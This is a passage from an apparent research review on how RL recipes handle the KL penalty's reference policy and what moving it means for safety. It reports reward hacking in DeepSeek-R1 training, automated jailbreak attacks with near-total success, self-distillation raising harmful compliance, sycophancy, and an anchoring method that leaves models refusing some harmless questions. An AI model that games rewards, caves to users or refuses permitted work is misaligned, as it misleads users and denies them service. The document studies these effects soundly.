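DeepSeek-R1 follows instructions far better than R1-Zero but never matched R1-Zero's scores on CNMO and GPQA. Making the reasoning more human-like might have lowered these scores, but the comparison cannot show that, because R1 also started again from the base model and trained on different data. Guo and colleagues attribute the initial drop in reasoning performance to the small size of the first fine-tuning set.

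### Four hundred steps of preference training

The last stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps, and only the final 400 included general instructions and rewards from preference models. The team had found that longer training on these rewards could lead to reward hacking. In the run they show, the score from the helpfulness reward model kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, fell.

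People had little direct part in the helpfulness reward. The team trained its reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses judged by DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier chat model. DeepSeek-V3 used the judging prompt from Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which the team later tested R1. R1's Arena-Hard score rose from 75.6 to 92.3 in the final stage, and some of that gain may reflect the shared prompt. But R1 also did well with human voters, tying for first place on Chatbot Arena in January 2025 in a ranking that corrects for style.

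The second stage kept most settings from the first. The first stage also used a coefficient of 0.001, and it reset the reference policy every 400 steps. If the team kept that interval, the last reset came at step 1,600, after 300 steps of preference training. For the final 100 steps, the team would have measured the penalty against a policy that had already adapted to the reward model. A short schedule limits the damage from such a reset, because the policy has little time to exploit the reward model further.

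Guo and colleagues do not compare runs that differ only in whether the reference policy is reset, so their results do not show whether the resets improved the model's reasoning, caused its language mixing or contributed to its reward hacking.

### NVIDIA's resets on demand

A team at NVIDIA reset the reference policy to keep a much smaller model improving. In *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, with rewards that a program could check. ProRL, a closely related NVIDIA recipe, also resets the reference and was the source of the idea for the summarization experiments described earlier.

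The NVIDIA team used a KL coefficient of 0.0001, a tenth of DeepSeek's. They report that the KL term can come to dominate the loss during training, so that the policy changes less and less. To counter this, they replaced the reference with a recent policy and reset the optimizer's state, which includes running averages of past gradients. Resetting these averages makes sense when the reference changes, since they still include gradients that pulled the policy toward the old reference.

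A large KL term in the loss does not necessarily mean a strong pull on the policy. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the reward term in the loss stays close to zero on average even when its gradient is large. The gradient is what changes the model. With the estimator the team describes, applied token by token, the penalty's effect on a sampled token is proportional to

β · (1 − π_ref/π)

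If the policy has made the token more likely than it was under the reference, this factor never exceeds 0.0001, while the reward's factor is typically around 1. The two become comparable only when the policy samples a token that it has made about 10,000 times less likely. The penalty could therefore act in occasional bursts, which would fit the sudden KL spikes the team saw. A small, steady pull from the penalty could also slow training late in a run, when the reward gradients from different responses mostly cancel. Measuring the two gradients would show whether either effect occurs, but the team reports only the KL divergence.

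The team reset the reference when validation scores fell sharply or stopped improving, not at fixed intervals. Training went through eight runs in sequence:

- Run 1 covered every subject except instruction following. It became unstable toward the end, and extending it caused a sharp drop on Codeforces.
- Run 2 began with a reset and otherwise kept the same setup. Validation scores started to improve again.
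- Run 3 added instruction-following data. The model eventually began to repeat its answers without stopping.
- Runs 4 and 5 penalized responses that did not end properly.
- Runs 6 and 7 doubled the number of responses per prompt from 16 to 32 and included two more resets.
- Run 8 doubled the context window to about 16,000 tokens and went back to 16 responses.

Run 2 comes closest to a test of resets, but the team changed the reference and the optimizer state together. They also do not say whether the run started from weights saved before or after the drop on Codeforces. If they used the earlier weights, that alone could explain much of the recovery, as it did when Wolf and colleagues returned policies to the SFT model.

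The final model gained 14.7 percentage points over the starting model in mathematics, 13.9 in coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles. The paper also gives the mathematics gain as 15.7 points. Some of the gain on puzzles came from formatting, because the starting model kept putting its answers in the wrong kind of tag. The results show that a small model can keep improving through a long run with several resets. How much the resets contributed is unclear, because the team also changed the data, rewards and sampling during the run, and compared the final model only with the starting model and with other models.

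The failure in run 3 also resembles DeepSeek's trouble with mixed languages. In both cases, the KL penalty did not prevent an unwanted behavior, and the developers corrected it with a reward that targeted it. This fix works only for problems that developers notice and can measure.

### Kimi's penalty toward the latest policy

Moonshot's *Kimi k1.5* (2025) describes a training algorithm that takes the current model as the reference at each iteration and resets the optimizer. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a later model that was also trained with reinforcement learning, using both real and synthetic environments.

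Xu, Lu and colleagues, who studied the method behind both models in February 2026, conclude that it does more than apply a KL penalty with a moving anchor. The loss itself shows one difference. With coefficient τ and π_old as the reference, the formula for an exact round rearranges to

τ · ln(π/π_old) = r − τ · ln Z

Kimi's loss replaces τ · ln Z with the average reward, which is easier to estimate. It uses least squares to fit τ times the log of the ratio between a response's new and old probabilities to the reward minus this average. The average reward and τ · ln Z are close when rewards vary little compared with τ, but not on hard questions. Suppose the model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, a correct answer earns one point, and τ = 0.1. An exact KL round would raise the success rate to 99.6%. The least-squares fit, solved exactly on responses from the old policy, would raise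 it to only about 26%.

A single Kimi round can therefore move the policy much less than a KL round with the same coefficient, and the β/k formula poorly predicts the result of several such rounds.

The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same approach with some changes. The objective subtracts τ · [ln(π/π_old)]² for each token, where π_old is the policy that generated the data, so one earlier model serves as both the "old" policy and the reference. The penalty is about 0.48τ whether a token's probability doubles or halves.

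The K2.5 team also added a hard limit. If a token's log ratio leaves a set range, its policy gradient becomes zero, whether or not the reward favors the token. The team found this essential for stable training on long tasks with many tool calls. The limit addresses a mismatch between the software for generating responses and the software for training, which assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. Like PPO's clipping, it does not limit the cumulative divergence.

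For open-ended tasks, K2.5's rewards come from language models that grade responses for qualities such as helpfulness, relevance and level of detail. The team uses several alternative grading rubrics to reduce reward hacking. People can use these rubrics to influence later rounds even when the reference has moved, but only for qualities that the rubrics mention.

### Recipes without a penalty

Some developers omit the KL penalty, and with it the reference policy. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, two open models from 2025, do this for tasks with rule-based rewards because the penalty slows training and may not improve results. DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, two other open recipes, also omit it.

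The NVIDIA team argues for keeping the KL penalty, at least for models like theirs. They say the case for dropping it often concerns base models with no fine-tuning, whereas their starting model could already reason coherently. In their tests, output variety collapsed early under plain GRPO without a penalty. A KL coefficient of 0.0001 reduced the collapse, but so did DAPO's looser clipping and an adaptive bonus for variety, so the penalty is one of several ways to keep a model exploring. DeepSeek kept the penalty for R1-Zero even though it started from a base model, which does not fit the NVIDIA team's distinction.

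The table summarizes how the recipes treat the reference.

| Recipe | Reference for the penalty | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | A recent policy | Every 400 steps |
| DeepSeek-R1, first reinforcement learning stage | A recent policy | Every 400 steps |
| DeepSeek-R1, second reinforcement learning stage | Probably a recent policy | Probably every 400 steps |
| *Scaling Up RL* | A recent policy | When scores fall or level off |
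| *Kimi k1.5* | The latest policy | Every iteration |
| *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* | The policy that generated the data | With each new batch of data |
| GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, rule-based tasks | None | – |
| DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero | None | – |
| Leading closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

None of these open recipes keeps the original reference throughout reinforcement learning. The sample is small and skews toward reasoning models trained with automatic checkers. Huang and colleagues find little consensus among developers of leading open models, even on which objective to optimize. Fixed references may be more common where a learned reward model supplies most of the training signal.

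Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the reinforcement learning objective, KL coefficient or reset schedule for their leading models. OpenAI described how it used the KL penalty for InstructGPT in 2022, but that does not show what it does now. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether these companies keep the reference policy fixed, update it or use none.

### The missing measurement

Even the detailed open reports do not give the cumulative divergence from the starting model. The NVIDIA team plots KL divergence across its runs but measures it from the current reference, so the curve drops to zero at each reset. DeepSeek gives the schedule and the coefficient but not the distance between R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3-Base. The K2.5 objective does not depend on any policy older than the previous one.

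Outsiders with enough computing power could fill part of this gap by measuring the total distance between the starting and final models. DeepSeek has released the weights of both R1-Zero and its base model, and NVIDIA's starting and final models are also public. These weights don't show how much of the distance built up between resets.

The result would also depend on which model counts as the original. NVIDIA started from a small model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the 800,000 examples from the R1 pipeline. Most of those examples came from a policy trained with a moving reference, and that policy had first been trained on edited R1-Zero outputs. Moonshot likewise used K2, K2 Thinking and several in-house expert models to generate candidate responses for K2.5's fine-tuning, with some human annotation.

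## What moving the reference means for safety

The danger of training without a permanent tie to the original reference depends on how much protection that reference gave and on what else keeps a model's behavior acceptable to people.

### The argument for concern

The case against moving the reference has four premises:

1. A fixed reference trained on human text limits how far training can push behavior. If rewards span a range of R, the optimum stays within R/β nats of that reference.
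2. Resets turn this limit on total distance into a limit on speed, because each round can add another R/β nats.
3. Monitoring each round separately then gives normal readings while the total grows. In the ten-round example, the per-round divergence was close to zero when the policy was farthest from the original.
4. A flaw that the model learns in one round becomes part of the next round's standard of normal behavior, so the penalty starts to protect it.

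If all four hold, many rounds that each look cautious could together take a model far from behavior that people recognize and accept. Late corrections would also have to overcome the penalty that developers added as a safeguard.

### How the penalty comes to protect an error

Suppose a model can answer a question honestly or flatter the user. The original reference flatters 10% of the time, and β = 0.5. In round 1, a faulty reward model scores the flattering answer 2 points higher than the honest one. From round 2 on, a corrected reward model scores the honest answer 1 point higher. The table shows how often the model flatters if every round reaches its optimum.

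| Round | Reward model | Fixed reference | Reference reset each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | Faulty | 86% | 86% |
| 2 | Corrected | 1.5% | 45% |
| 3 | Corrected | 1.5% | 10% |
| 4 | Corrected | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 5 | Corrected | 1.5% | 0.2% |

Removing the error takes one corrected round with a fixed reference, but three with resets. In round 2, cutting flattery from 86% to 1.5% would raise the expected reward by 0.84 points. The penalty for a policy that flatters 1.5% of the time is only 0.03 points when measured from the original reference, but 0.93 points when measured from the reset reference, which flatters 86% of the time. With the reset reference, the penalty for full correction would exceed the gain in reward, so the round's optimum is 45% flattery.

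The example also supports a counterargument, because correct rewards accumulate across resets just as faulty ones do. By round 5, the model flatters less often than it ever could with a fixed reference. If later rewards consistently oppose an error, resets delay its correction but don't prevent it.

Resetting the reference makes an error permanent if later rewards neither favor nor penalize it. If the corrected reward model scored both answers equally, a fixed reference would bring flattery back to 10%, but resets would leave it at 86% no matter how many rounds followed. This probably applies to many habits of tone and hedging, because no reward scores them directly.

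Real training adds another obstacle, since a model can learn from honest answers only if it still produces some. Wolf and colleagues attribute their overoptimized policies' failure to recover to a loss of variety.

### How much protection a fixed reference gives

How much a fixed reference restrains a model depends on the strength of the penalty. At the coefficient of 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*, with rewards between 0 and 1, the limit for a single round is 1,000 nats, which rules out very little. Three rounds with resets at β = 0.3 have a limit of 10R nats, half the limit for a fixed reference at β = 0.05. Even a tight limit can allow a rare harmful act to become much more likely, because raising its probability from one in a million to one in a thousand adds only about 0.006 nats.

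Moving away from the reference also doesn't necessarily cause harm. Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that moving away from the SFT model is "not inherently bad" and is beneficial if quality improves. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which a model can move any distance without becoming less safe.

One analysis treats a response as one of several paths, each with its own chance of succeeding at the task and its own chance of being safe. An exact round multiplies a path's probability by exp(g/β), where g is its chance of success. If success and safety are statistically independent under the reference, this leaves average safety unchanged. The same holds when the reference is reset between rounds, because k exact rounds multiply the probability by exp(kg/β), which still depends only on the path's chance of success.

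Independence is a strong assumption. It is plausible for a mathematics question, where safe and unsafe paths may be equally likely to reach the right answer, but it fails if the model learns that ignoring a restriction helps it finish a task. The formula also treats each prompt separately, whereas training a real network on mathematics can change how it responds to harmful requests. Developers compute the KL penalty on training prompts, so in a run that contains only mathematics, even a fixed reference limits changes in refusal behavior only indirectly.

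For cases without independence, Cho and colleagues prove that the change in average safety is at most the square root of

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = sum over all y of π(y)²/π_ref(y) − 1

An average safety rate cannot change by more than 1, so the bound is uninformative once it exceeds 1. In the ten-round example, the bound is 0.60 after two rounds and 1.59 after three. Closeness to the reference therefore guarantees safety only over short distances. A model that moves farther loses this guarantee but has not necessarily become unsafe.

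Limiting how far the model drifts in each round is still useful, because developers can inspect the model between rounds and stop or return to an earlier version. Developers who measure each round's drift separately can miss the total drift only if they don't also measure it directly.

People can also influence the model through new comparisons, safety training and evaluation. These can work better than a penalty toward the original reference, which may never have learned the desired behavior. If developers froze the reference before they taught the model to refuse harmful requests, the penalty would make the new refusals harder to learn. But people can only label, train or test for behaviors they have thought of. A strong penalty toward the original also preserves behaviors that nobody has listed, including bad ones.

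### Refusals when the reference moves

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested whether updating the reference made models easier to jailbreak. They ran two automated attacks on models trained with the update settings that had scored best on Llama 3. One attack, GPTFuzz, repeatedly alters prompt templates to find ones that work on many harmful questions. The table shows the percentage of questions on which GPTFuzz's best template succeeded.

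| Training method | Fixed reference | Soft updates | Hard updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 97 | 99 | 98 |
| IPO | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| KTO | 99 | 96 | 94 |

The other attack, ReNeLLM, used GPT-4 as the attacker and succeeded every time against every model. The largest difference in the table favors moving the reference, but the attacks worked so well that the test could hardly have detected any loss of safety. The test also covers only single runs on fixed preference data, not repeated rounds in which a model learns from its own output.

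*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) comes closer to testing a moving reference over many rounds. In self-distillation, one model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher receives a prompt plus some extra text, while the student receives only the prompt and learns to match the teacher's token probabilities. The updated student then becomes the next teacher. There is no reward, but the teacher serves as a reference that moves at every step.

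The researchers used 20 harmful prompts, all of which the initial models answered safely or refused. The extra text was harmless, and in one condition it was only the word "Excellent". They measured compliance with harmful requests on SORRY-Bench, a separate test of 440 unsafe questions. When the teacher wrote the training responses, compliance rose from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 14B and from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 14B. When the student wrote them, compliance rose to between 47% and 57%. Telling the teacher not to help left harmful behavior about the same or reduced it.

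These figures are peaks, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues selected the checkpoint that scored worst for safety on validation questions. Randomly chosen harmless prompts did not cause the effect, but those the researchers selected for their predicted influence did. With 5 harmful and 15 harmless prompts, Qwen3's compliance fell from 31% to 14% when the student wrote the responses.

Compliance did not rise when the researchers froze the teacher at the initial model. This control is the best available evidence that a moving reference can weaken safety, but the training data also differed, because the frozen teacher kept supplying the same 20 safe answers while the moving teacher wrote new ones in each pass. Having a frozen teacher score new responses from the student would separate the effect of the reference from the effect of the data.

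Before training, adding "Excellent" to a prompt left compliance about the same or reduced it, so the effect probably doesn't just repeat what the word did at the start. Either the word's influence changed as the model changed, or the word was already shifting the opening tokens, but too slightly to show up in compliance rates. Abdel Sadek and colleagues favor the second explanation. They measured KL divergence from the initial model at each token position and found that it grew during training, mostly in the first few tokens of an answer, which often determine whether a model refuses.

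In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tracked safety during Absolute-Zero training, in which a model invents coding tasks and learns by solving them. They trained two 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models for 200 steps and tested them on harmful requests every 10 steps. The share of safe responses trended downward in both models. The researchers did not vary the reference, so the decline could come from the tasks, the reward or the general effects of further training rather than the reference.

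They also found a loss of safety that no reference policy could have prevented, because the model's weights did not change. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B collected strategies from its past work over three rounds. With those strategies in its context, it refused 54.4% of requests for risky code, down from 99.4%.

*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (Liu, Fu and Ho, 2026) tracked refusals in three instruction-tuned models over 500 steps of self-training, using training objectives without a KL penalty. The models refused 96% to 99% of harmful requests at the start and about 70% to 75% at the end. Cho and colleagues used an objective with a KL penalty and report that reinforcement learning with checked answers maintained or improved safety on five sets of unsafe prompts. The two projects also used different tasks and training methods, so their results do not show that the penalty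 caused the difference.

As a remedy, Liu and colleagues anchored only the internal features that contributed most to refusals, less than 2% of the total. They penalized changes in those features' activity relative to the frozen original model. Switching the features off in a Llama model cut refusals from 96% to 49%. With the anchor, refusals stayed above 95% and task performance improved about as much as without it. A safety reward model was less effective at slowing the loss of refusals and reduced the performance gains.

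The anchor may also make a model too cautious. At the recommended setting, the model refused fewer than 18% of harmless questions, which could still be a substantial share. The approach shows that developers can preserve a chosen behavior while the rest of the model changes, but they have to know which behavior to preserve. Liu and colleagues did not compare the approach with an ordinary KL penalty, using either a fixed or a moving reference.

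### Sycophancy, variety and readable reasoning

The effect of an anchor on sycophancy depends on which model serves as the original reference. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five model lineages. Every pretrained model gave more weight to a claim from a professor than to one from an unreliable source. The tendency to abandon a correct answer because the user objected was largely absent from pretrained models but present in every later checkpoint, including those whose only post-training was SFT.

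A penalty toward an SFT model can therefore preserve a tendency to give in, while a penalty toward the pretrained model would discourage it. However, the study compares training stages, not repeated rounds. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), the earlier evidence that preference training strengthens sycophancy also doesn't establish how much of the effect comes from the reward, the optimization algorithm or their interaction.

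Much of a model's output diversity can disappear before reinforcement learning begins. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares two model lineages trained in the same three stages. SFT removed 62% of the base model's diversity in the "Think" lineage and 38% in the "Instruct" lineage. Keeping such an SFT model as the reference helps preserve the remaining diversity but cannot restore what SFT removed.

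The data used in each round also affect the variety of outputs. *DIVE* (2025) describes a method of repeated self-improvement that draws more responses per question and keeps data from all earlier rounds. On two mathematics datasets, its outputs scored 10% to 45% higher on measures of diversity than those of the plain method, with no loss of quality.

A model's written reasoning can get worse even as its answers improve. *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025) reports tests of a model after every 50 training iterations. The model gave more correct answers as training went on, but its written reasoning more often contained factual errors or missing steps. A developer who scored only final answers would have seen steady improvement.

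The evidence on readability is harder to connect to the reference. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* finds that DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mix nonsensical phrases and random words into their reasoning, while Claude models write more legibly. R1-Zero had a moving reference, and its reasoning also mixed languages, but these models differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. The R1 result may also depend on how the model is hosted. *r1 cot illegibility revisited* describes rerunning the original code through a different provider, and one reader reported that they also had trouble reproducing the finding.

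These studies of repeated training show that refusals, variety and sound reasoning can decline while a model improves at its task. Because none of the studies varies only the reference, they can't establish how much of the decline a fixed reference would have prevented.

### What a developer could measure

The most direct measure of drift is the KL divergence from the frozen original, taken at each reset on a fixed set of prompts. The set should include harmful requests, personal advice and other subjects outside the training data. Results for each token position are also useful, because a shift of 3 nats in the opening words of a 500-token answer averages only 0.006 nats per token but could turn a refusal into compliance.

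The usual direction of KL divergence, which averages over the current model's answers, is insensitive to lost behaviors. Suppose the original model added a warning to 5% of its answers, and the current model does so once in a million. The divergence is only 0.05 nats in the usual direction but 0.49 nats when averaged over the original model's answers, so developers should measure both.

Neither figure shows whether a change is good or bad, and both can miss rare acts, as small benchmarks do.

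Developers could also track the probability that each model gives to human writing outside its training data. A steady fall across rounds would suggest that the model is becoming a worse model of how people write. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) similarly tracked perplexity over ten rounds of self-training. Perplexity rises as the probability a model gives to a text falls.

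This measurement needs text that was not in the training data, and the result can mislead in both directions. A model may predict human writing well when shown a passage but write very differently when answering a user. It may also give human text lower probabilities only because training has made it favor a particular format. Since people also write threats and scams, a model that predicts human text well is not necessarily safe.

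Behavioral tests at each reset can check the most important qualities, including refusals, honesty under pressure, variety and readable reasoning. Developers should compare the results with the original model's as well as the previous round's. Suppose a model refuses 95% of 500 harmful requests, and its refusal rate falls by one percentage point per round. The standard error of the difference between two consecutive rounds is about 1.4 points, so each decline is hard to distinguish from noise. After ten rounds, the refusal rate is 10 points below the original model's, which is easy to detect.

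A sycophancy test that counts changed answers can miss a model's growing sensitivity to what users say. Yao and colleagues measure how far the model's own answer leads the user's suggested answer in log probability, before and after the user makes a claim. They call the drop in this lead the push. If a claim cuts the lead from 3 nats to 1, the push is 2. If the same claim cuts the lead from 6 nats to 1 several rounds later, the push is 5. The model keeps its answer both times because its greater initial confidence in the later round offsets its greater sensitivity to the claim.

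Readability tests can fail in a similar way. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that an explanation can be coherent in every part yet skip steps that only a strong model can fill in. A strong model grading the explanation may fill in those steps itself and overlook the gap, so developers should also test whether people or weaker models can follow the reasoning.

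Developers can combine such measurements into an alarm. *SAHOO* (2026) describes one for models that repeatedly improve themselves. Its drift scores stayed between 0.32 and 0.35, below the critical threshold of 0.44, while task performance improved by 3.8% to 18.3%. The paper only implicitly compares this with unmonitored self-improvement, so the result does not show that the alarm kept drift low. A combined score can also stay low despite a sharp decline in one behavior if the others are stable.

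All behavioral tests miss what their designers did not think to include, and they become less informative if developers repeatedly use the same scores to choose checkpoints. It would help to keep some tests out of those decisions, and to have people read a fresh sample of answers from the original and current models without knowing which model wrote each one. Readers can notice a change in tone or judgment that no existing test covers, though they too will miss behavior that is rare or looks reasonable.
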